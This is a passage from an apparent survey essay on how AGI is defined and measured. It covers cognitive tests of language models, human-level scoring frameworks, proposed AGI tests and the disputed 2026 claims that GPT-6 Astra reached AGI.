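A model that scored 0.9 on describing minds and 0.6 on predicting behaviour from them would have a gap of 0.3. A gap near zero could mean the model was good at both or bad at both, so a tester has to report the two scores as well. Even the prediction questions are about characters in a story. A fuller test would make the model's own success depend on what another person believed, as in teaching or negotiation.

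Neither test covers the part of empathy that involves sharing another's feelings. A model can write "I'm so sorry" because people usually write it in such situations, so the words alone are little evidence that it shares the feeling. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do (its propensities). Caring about others, as far as an outsider can observe it, is mainly a propensity.

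### Holding back and knowing when to stop

Psychologists often test inhibition with the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to name the ink's colour. In Hou and colleagues' version, a written label gives the colour and the model has to ignore the word.

| | Accuracy when word and colour agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Answers with the word itself when they conflict |
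|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 93% | 4% |
| Models | 93% | 56% | 38% |

The models made the errors that a failure of inhibition would produce, so the test probably measures something like inhibition. The gap was much smaller among the nine largest models and may not exist for them.

In the go/no-go task, a person presses a key for one colour and holds back for another. People wrongly pressed in 21 percent of the "no-go" trials, and none of the nine largest models did. People have to stop a movement they are already preparing, under time pressure, while the models only had to apply a written rule without time pressure, so the result doesn't show that the models have superhuman self-control.

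*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a card-sorting test in which the player has to discover a hidden rule, such as matching by colour, and drop it when it changes. In an easy version, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found all six rules and almost never persisted with an old one. Grok 4.1 Fast persisted about a third of the time and completed only one rule on average. It needed about 38 attempts to find the first rule, compared with six for the other two, so its main difficulty may have been finding rules rather than dropping them.

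Models don't always suppress their habits when told to. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) told six widely used models to answer without showing any reasoning. The models often wrote out their reasoning anyway, especially on open-ended questions. This behavioural test doesn't distinguish inability from a conflict of goals. Models that followed the instruction tended to be less accurate on open-ended questions, so a model that didn't follow it may have been prioritising accuracy.

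Lindsey tested whether a model could control its internal representations. When the model was told to copy out a sentence without thinking about aquariums, its activations represented aquariums less strongly than when it was told to think about them, but more strongly than when they weren't mentioned. The model could regulate the representation but did not fully suppress it.

The most practical form of self-control for a working AI agent may be giving up on a task it can't complete. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) counts how often agents carried on with tasks they could not complete because they lacked something essential, and finds that they frequently did. This measures what agents do, not what they say, but it can't show by itself why they continue. *From Knowing to Acting* distinguishes an agent that does not know from one that knows but acts wrongly, and only the second lacks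 self-control.

### What generality requires

Goertzel's requirements imply a need for metacognition when resources are limited. A system that meets situations its makers did not foresee will sometimes be unable to handle them. If attempts use up scarce resources, it needs some way to decide when to go ahead, when to ask for help and when to learn more. It therefore needs a model of at least its own abilities, though not necessarily a single concept like SELF in NARS.

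Inhibition is needed for a similar reason. New situations often resemble old ones that called for a different response, so a system that can't hold back the familiar response will fail in them. A system that does long tasks also has to keep to a goal despite distractions. Regulating emotion matters only if the system has emotions, or something like the satisfaction values in NARS that can distort its judgement.

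Whether a general intelligence needs theory of mind depends on the contexts chosen. A machine that explores the sea floor alone may never need it, but one that does most paid human work will, because nurses, teachers and salespeople constantly have to predict what others think and feel. Recognising emotions is part of that work. Sharing emotions would make a machine more like a human, as would having goals that nobody supplied, at least in Jaeger's sense, but neither is necessary for generality. People may have other good reasons to want a machine that cares about them.

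General intelligence also does not require a system to give a true account of its own thinking, since many people would fail that requirement. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes.

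## Human level as a measuring standard

A list of abilities does not specify how well a machine has to perform at each one, or whose performance it has to match. Since 2023, researchers have tried to define "human-level" with scores, which has meant choosing which abilities to test, which people to use as the standard and how to combine the results. These choices can determine whether a machine passes.

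### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated performance and generality as separate dimensions in *Levels of AGI* (2023). Their grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, and its rows are levels of performance relative to people's.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Ordinary software, such as a calculator |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
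| 2, Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3, Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso | Better than 99 percent of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues class Deep Blue as a virtuoso narrow system and put the language models of 2023 at the first level of the general column, "emerging AGI". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises that level as matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks.

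From the second level upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill. Most adults can't play the violin, so a machine could beat the median adult by playing one tune badly, but matching the median violinist would be much harder.

Morris and colleagues' grid sorts systems into levels, but they supplied no fixed set of tasks for testing systems in the general column. Two people could therefore agree on everything a system can do and still put it on different levels.

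### Scores out of 100

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed a definition that is closer to a test. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of a person's skills.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide which abilities to test. It arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow ones such as mentally rotating a shape at the bottom. Psychologists arrived at these groups through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. For example, if scores for rotating shapes and imagining folded paper are more closely linked to each other than either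 is to vocabulary scores, the two tests probably belong to the same broad ability. Most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory to some extent.

The definition has ten components, worth 10 points each.

| Component | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain an idea from economics | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
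| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
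| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 12 came from tasks with images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process in this assessment. A person blind from birth could lose up to 14 points, 10 for visual processing and 4 for visual working memory, without being any less generally intelligent.

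A score of 100 is also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of a particular pose in Greek sculpture. Few graduates could answer all of these and also do calculus and judge musical pitch. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that full marks represent a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every component, not just someone with a college degree.

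The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available and rephrase questions that a model may have seen in training, but this means graders may disagree. For example, GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. The sample test for adaptation is card sorting, yet GPT-5 did very well on the easy card-sorting test in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. The difference might come from the version of the test or the model's reasoning settings. Adaptation is worth only one point, but many of the other tasks leave similar room for judgement.

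### What a 2026 model might score

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model could not beat GPT-5's score in mathematics, even by proving new theorems, because GPT-5 already had full marks. It could gain the most in long-term memory storage, where 10 points remained.

Whether a 2026 model deserves those points depends partly on whether saved notes count as memory. A model that can save notes could do some of the tasks, such as recalling a grocery list or an address from earlier in the day. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength masks a weakness. Their examples are feeding a model huge amounts of text because it can't remember earlier sessions, and giving it a search engine because it can't reliably recall facts. They argue that processing long texts is expensive and will not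 be enough for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

This is a good reason to include tasks that last for weeks, but a weaker reason to deny points to a system that completes them by unusual means, such as keeping notes, since people also use diaries and shopping lists. If notes are a poor substitute for memory, a long enough test should show it.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score for newer models. GPT-5 scores 150 points, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they are not percentages of human ability, and a gain of 12 points does not show which abilities improved.

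### Two systems with the same total

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. An all-rounder could reach the same total by scoring 9 out of 10 on every component. To simplify the comparison, we can assume that a score of 9 means a 90 percent chance of doing whatever part of a job needs that ability, and that failures are independent.

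| | All-rounder | System with amnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 9 | 0 |
| Each of the other nine components | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |
| Success at a job that needs reading and mathematics | 81% | 100% |
| Success at a job that also needs last week's instructions | 73% | 0% |

The system with amnesia is the better choice for checking a set of accounts in one sitting, but it would be useless as an assistant that has to remember each client's preferences. The total score doesn't predict either result, and it also depends on how the components are weighted. If memory storage were worth 20 points and the other components shared the remaining 80, the all-rounder would still score 90, but the system with amnesia would drop to 80.

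The paper compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which suggests using the lowest of the ten scores instead of the sum. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score 0, hiding all the progress between them, and a blind person might also score close to 0. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores with the total, which avoids both problems but no longer gives a simple answer to how close a system is to AGI.

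### DeepMind's profiles

In a 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues propose giving an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of ten faculties, without combining the results into a total. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties to work together.

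*A Definition of AGI* has no separate component for several of these, including attention, metacognition and executive functions such as holding back a habitual response. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across other components, with 2 points for theory of mind and some credit for recognising facial expressions. Burnell and colleagues also list abilities that are easy to overlook, such as remembering to do something at the right moment, learning by watching others, and forgetting outdated information. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of the total.

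The human sample would consist of adults with at least an upper secondary education, chosen to represent the population in other respects. They would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. An independent body would check the tasks, which developers would not see beforehand.

The two groups disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because people will use the system as a whole. They recognise that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. Giving the human participants a search engine too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

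The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones. One of them scores above the human median on all ten faculties, a standard most people would not meet. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would. Another of the hypothetical systems scores in the 99th percentile on all ten, which is probably beyond any human being.

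Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. If most people get every question right on an easy test, a machine that gets 97 percent right will be near the bottom of the human range. On a hard test with widely spread scores, a difference of three percentage points might hardly change its rank.

### Whether one number can summarise a model

A single total score would lose little information if models that did better on one test also did better on the others. Krakauer found this largely true of 19 models on five benchmarks, with one component accounting for 90 percent of the variance. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so it matters how much of this common factor remains after controlling for release date.

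Only 246 of the 546 cells in Krakauer's full table of models and benchmarks contain a score, because developers seldom report results for new models on old tests, and old models often have no results on new ones. He put the scores for each benchmark on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in this sum.

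Krakauer then estimated how fast scores on each benchmark had risen over time and subtracted the trend. Release dates accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. One component still explained 77 percent of the remaining variance, so models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others. When he shuffled the scores at random 10,000 times, the shuffled data almost never produced a first component as large as the real one. He found no statistically reliable second component.

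Krakauer also reports that the common factor explained 92 percent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 percent among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to developers specialising their models. But by 2024 many models were close to full marks on the older benchmarks, which leaves little variation for a common factor to explain. Seven models in each group are too few to tell which explanation is right.

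After removing the common factor, Krakauer found mostly negative correlations between benchmarks, averaging −0.24, and concluded that getting better at some things makes models worse at others. Most of this negative correlation comes from the method. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing the common factor amounts to subtracting each model's average score. What remains must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. If the remaining variation is similar across the benchmarks, the average correlation must be −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not there was any trade-off between abilities.

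The pairs that remained positive were competition mathematics with PhD-level science questions, and school arithmetic with programming. *A Definition of AGI* would instead count school arithmetic and competition mathematics as the same ability. These pairings hint that the groups psychologists found in people may not be the natural groups for machines, but the sample was only 19 models.

One number is therefore a reasonable summary of how models compare in knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. But none of Krakauer's five core benchmarks tests hearing, vision or memory from one day to the next, so the common factor is no reason to trust a total that includes those abilities. GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage, which suggests that such a total can be a poor summary.

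### Which person to compare with

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the least demanding of the common standards. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that by AGI he means a machine that can handle "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", and perhaps others too. He now calls this "minimal AGI" and, according to The Decoder, distinguishes it from "full AGI", which would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI.

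| Standard | What a system has to match | The best systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person | Mental tasks that most people can do | Succeed at most, but are unreliable at some very simple ones |
| Well-educated adult | High scores across ten components | No published total; GPT-5 had 57 in 2025 |
| Top experts | The best human work in every field | Match or surpass it in parts of mathematics, but not in every field |

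Legg has proposed testing for minimal AGI in two stages. A system first has to pass a large set of tasks that people can typically do. Teams with full access to the system then spend months looking for a task of this kind that it fails. The search makes it hard for developers to prepare for the test, but the result depends on what counts as a failure. People also misread signs and miscount objects when they are tired, so a fair rule would be that a system fails if it makes such mistakes more often than a typical person.

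In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related tasks. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related tasks. Small error rates add up quickly. If a system has a 97 percent chance of success on each try and its failures are random, it will succeed four times in a row only about 89 percent of the time.

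Across all 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did on text. The results do not measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues looked for failures that people would find shocking and kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once.

In September 2026 the AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that he expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and GPT-6 Astra could not. Judging by the exam, whether he was right seems to depend on whether "could not" means being unable to do a task at all or failing to do it reliably. Given four tries, the best five models solved something in every family of tasks, so they had at least some ability but did not use it reliably.

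Legg's forecasts imply that minimal AGI has not yet arrived. In the interview that The Decoder covered, he put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50 percent. In November 2026 he provisionally estimated a 65 percent chance that it would arrive before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

At the other extreme, researchers can compare a machine with many experts at once. Humanity's Last Exam contains questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in subjects ranging from physics to the humanities. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that its makers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, and that the best model scored 8 percent in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent, with tools, for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. One person would probably score far lower.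 But Hendrycks and colleagues exclude this kind of knowledge, saying that they are not measuring "a superhuman aggregate" of educated people.

Anyone who compares machines with top experts also has to specify which machine they mean. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that an internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, while GPT-6 Astra only put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Producing the proof is therefore not evidence of what Astra can do. A team of human specialists can likewise achieve more than any one of its members.

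People usually meet these standards in order, because someone who can do research mathematics can almost certainly count mugs. Machines can meet part of the expert standard before they reliably meet the one for a typical person, so it is misleading to picture them progressing from one standard to the next.

### Whether human tests work for machines

The same test can measure different things in people and machines. A person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards is probably good at holding information in mind while working with it. A short program can reverse a million digits, but we can't infer from this whether it could follow a conversation. Psychologists can draw broad conclusions from short tests only because they have studied how the results relate to other abilities in people.

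David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined benchmark results for 591 language models and found a common factor that explained about 66 percent of the variance. Krakauer reports that they described the benchmarks as measuring achievement rather than intelligence. This achievement resembled crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The models they studied predate GPT-6 Astra, whose success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 would be hard to explain by stored knowledge alone.

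Both groups try to guard against this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities and treat success on any one set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues want several tasks with different formats for each faculty, so that a trick that works for one format won't help with the rest. They judge a system by what it accomplishes, so they also accept that a faculty may work differently in a machine.

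This is a good answer if the scores only record performance on the tasks. A system that can plan 50 different kinds of trip can plan trips, even if it doesn't plan as a person does. But the objection still applies when the scores are used to predict performance on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with weak social understanding to do badly at work with people. However, they say researchers don't yet know how well scores on their faculties predict real performance, so they recommend testing a system on the actual work before anyone relies on it.

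### The missing body

Physical skill plays little part in any of the three frameworks. *Levels of AGI* covers non-physical tasks. Burnell and colleagues list motor control under generation, but leave touch and smell out of the detailed taxonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

Excluding physical ability is reasonable because a person who becomes paralysed does not become less intelligent, and a machine should not lose points for lacking good hands. It also makes testing much cheaper. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not apply the exclusion consistently. They give up to 3 points for how natural a system's voice sounds and how smoothly it converses, and 1 point for how quickly and accurately it can move a mouse pointer.

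Controlling a body is also partly a mental ability. Someone learning to carry a full tray through a crowd has to judge distances, predict what other people will do and correct small errors before they grow. *A Definition of AGI* covers some of this with questions about pictures, such as which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, though answering such a question is much easier than closing the suitcase.

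To tell whether a failure comes from the AI system or the robot's hardware, researchers could have a person operate the same robot by remote control. If the person can make coffee with it in an unfamiliar kitchen and the AI system can't, the hardware isn't the cause. If neither can, researchers learn little from the test about the system's intelligence. The distinction would matter less for a definition such as Gubrud's, which requires a machine to replace people in industrial and military operations, because a system that can't do the physical work fails whatever the cause.

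## Tests for AGI and the 2026 claims that it has arrived

Some researchers have tried to replace long lists of abilities with one task so demanding that only a general intelligence could do it. Others have used a large class of tasks, usually paid work. Both groups hoped this would make AGI easy to recognise. But when two leading figures in the industry announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a test that would show whether it had.

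### Four tests

| Test | What a machine has to do | What it tests best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Pass for a person in written conversation | Breadth of knowledge and understanding | Physical action, and learning over weeks or months |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Coping with surroundings nobody prepared it for | Breadth, and transfer to other tasks |
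| Robot student | Earn a university degree by attending classes | Learning in many subjects | Skills that no course teaches |
| Employment test | Do the jobs that people do for pay | Breadth at a skilled level | Transfer, and whatever people do unpaid |

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950. It tests breadth because the judge can bring up any subject, so developers can't prepare an answer to every question. How much passing proves depends on the judges and how long they have. According to MIRI, a program would have had to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that included sound and pictures to win the $100,000 Loebner Prize. A machine can also fail by being too capable, since correctly multiplying ten-digit numbers within a second would give it away.

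Turing's paper also suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments, because nobody could write rules for every possible answer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes this idea in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Such learning is closer to Goertzel's requirements than conversation is, but the imitation game doesn't test for it, because the judge might not question the machine until its training is over.

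The coffee test has the opposite weakness, because the kitchen is new each time but the task is always coffee.

Goertzel said in 2012 that he would accept a robot as an AGI if it could enrol in a human university, take classes as people do and get its degree. Language models make this test harder to interpret, because their training text probably covers most of the curriculum. A model that could pass the final exam on the first day of a course would learn little from taking it. An examiner could test the robot before and after each course and count only the improvement.

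Nilsson first required AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He later required only the capability to automate them, since many of today's jobs will probably disappear. MIRI suggests listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. Probably no single person could pass them all, so this standard would be stricter than "human-level" implies. It also has a loophole, because one program could pass the driving test and another the accountancy exam, so that both jobs could be automated without any general intelligence.

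MIRI leaned towards the employment test in 2013 but warned that people had misjudged such landmarks before. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". MIRI adds that a researcher in the 1960s might have thought the same of a driverless car, without guessing that Google would first map almost every road in the country in great detail. Anyone who proposes a single test is assuming that nobody will find such a shortcut.

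### Definitions based on paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so matching them is not enough. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this definition includes a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She said it also puts productivity ahead of care and ethical judgement.

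When work is measured by pay, a change in wages can change whether a system counts as an AGI. Suppose an economy consists of 60 carers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 programmers who earn $100,000. A system that outperforms every programmer but can't do care work covers 69 percent of the work by pay and 40 percent by number of jobs, so whether it does "most" of the work depends on how one counts. If competition from the system then pushed programmers' pay down to $40,000, its share by pay would fall to 47 percent, and it would no longer be an AGI by that measure even though its abilities were the same.

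Employers also care how often a worker finishes the job. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra can work alone for 12 hours at 50 percent reliability but only 70 minutes at 80 percent. The charter doesn't specify how reliable a system has to be, so two people could accept both figures and still disagree about whether Astra outperforms a human worker.

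The essay also describes a San Francisco shop that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests without proper thought, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many people also run shops badly, so one failure is weak evidence. But a trial like this is closer to Nilsson's test than an exam is, because the mistakes have time to add up.

### Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911

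Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of discovery, which The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The cut-off date helps examiners tell whether a system has worked out an answer or reproduced it from its training data, which is difficult in most tests of language models. Modern models are trained on many explanations of relativity. Training data that ended in 1911 would include special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces, but not general relativity. The examiners would know the correct theory, and the system could check its own theory against a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain.

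Success would be strong evidence that a system could go well beyond its training data, but much weaker evidence of breadth, since a system might excel at physics and still be bad at planning a wedding. Failure would prove little about human-level intelligence, because nearly every physicist of the time also failed to find the theory.

The test also limits how much a system can read, since far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness would probably not accept this as an excuse. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still learn and reason much better.

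### Why partial progress is harder to test

Goertzel argued in his 2014 survey that full human-level AGI would be easier to test for than partial progress towards it. In the robot student test, for example, a robot that earns a degree in the ordinary way has done what a human student does. But if it has passed half its courses, it may be halfway to general intelligence or at the limit of what its method can do, and its grades won't show which.

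His argument depends on people recognising the complete case when they see it. The leading systems of 2026 were better than most people at mathematics but still unreliable at some very simple tasks. Supporters and critics could therefore disagree about whether such a system had reached human-level intelligence or had made only partial progress towards it.

### The announcements of September 2026

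OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He thought the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" but left users to decide whether it met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he had said that either Astra or the model before or after it would cross most people's threshold.

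Brockman linked the new era to Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was congratulating OpenAI, which had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasts his post with an essay OpenAI published the same day. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

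Huang had already said in March that AGI existed, and he defined it then, which he did not do in September. R&D World reports that his definition was an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A narrow program with one lucky idea might meet his definition.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus wrote in *Pause OpenAI, now* (2026) that Astra "probably wasn't AGI". He and two colleagues argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who make such claims confuse high benchmark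 scores with flexibility in the real world.

Accounts differ on whether Brockman gave a definition. The AGI Society says neither he nor Huang did, while The Next Web says Brockman used another of OpenAI's phrases, systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked in Information Age which humans the phrase means, what the system would be smarter at, and with what tools. The difference between the accounts matters little in practice, because nobody could test Astra against the phrase without first answering such questions.

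Others disagreed about the date as well as the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Semafor reported that by early 2026 the physicist who coined the term had also said that AGI existed. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis still expected it to take another two to three years.

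Huxiu's essay argues that if a system had really crossed the AGI threshold, people would have stopped disputing it. This follows only if everyone has the same threshold in mind, because people who mean different things by "AGI" can keep disagreeing however capable the systems become.

### How Astra compared with the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed. The society found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, but no generally accepted test that could determine from this evidence whether Astra was an AGI.

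Astra's strongest results were on FrontierMath's hardest tier and ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reported lower scores on other tests, including 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The OSWorld result is somewhat at odds with Brockman's reasons, since computer use was the ability he had linked to the start of the AGI era.

For two of the older proposals, the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to originate something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. This is a strange requirement for a language model, because developers can't trace most of its ordinary sentences back to their design either. An evaluator would have to decide what counts as an explanation before the test could exclude anything.

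The society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Some tests in the society's survey, such as the coffee test and the robot student, need a body, so Astra can't take them until someone connects it to a robot. The missing results leave Huang's unqualified claim without support in that area, though they don't show that Astra would fail.

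The society objected to crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof because another model produced it. The same objection applies to any claim of generality. If one system could be credited with the achievements of several, a company could easily demonstrate breadth by combining the best results of all its models, even though no customer could use a single system that did everything on the list.

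Goertzel tried Astra and told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. The first remark is weaker criticism than it sounds, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be human-level by most definitions. The second is more serious, because he regards inventing new activities as central to general intelligence.

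### The ten tasks

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

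| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow and discuss a new film; do the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
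| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

They left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on advances in robotics. Developers may not split the work among ten separate systems, but they may tailor a system to each task, with suggested limits of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. This rule is practical for a bet but generous by Goertzel's standards, since a system that needs weeks of expert help with each new task is not doing all the adapting itself.

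Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The scoring supports this objection, since a system that did the first six perfectly and none of the last four would fall two short of the threshold, although few people could do all six. Even the "ordinary" tasks include writing obituaries as long and as good as those in the *New York Times*. Passing would therefore be impressive evidence of generality, but failing would not show that a system was below the human level.

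In early September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on an online physics forum, quotes the remark. The case that AI has succeeded at three or more of the tasks has since become stronger.

Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 is already good evidence that it can learn new games, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. For scientific discovery, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes how an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. Computer science has no Nobel Prize, so the bet's judges would have to decide whether such a discovery qualifies.

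AI is also closer to completing the proof-conversion task. In October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45 percent came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). But a model that writes its own proof can choose a convenient form. Marcus and Brundage's clarified version of the task requires the AI to convert every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

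These achievements come from at least three models, including two that the public can't use. They show that AI can do more of the tasks than Marcus's remark suggests, but they don't show that a single system can do them all.

### Contracts, investment and politics

The definition of AGI once directly affected OpenAI's business, because its agreement with Microsoft contained terms that depended on reaching AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, cite a leaked agreement in which the two companies' criterion was whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. This criterion would be easier for a court to apply than Goertzel's list, but it would measure commercial success. A general system might therefore fail if its makers gave it away, and designing one very profitable drug might be enough for a narrow program to pass.

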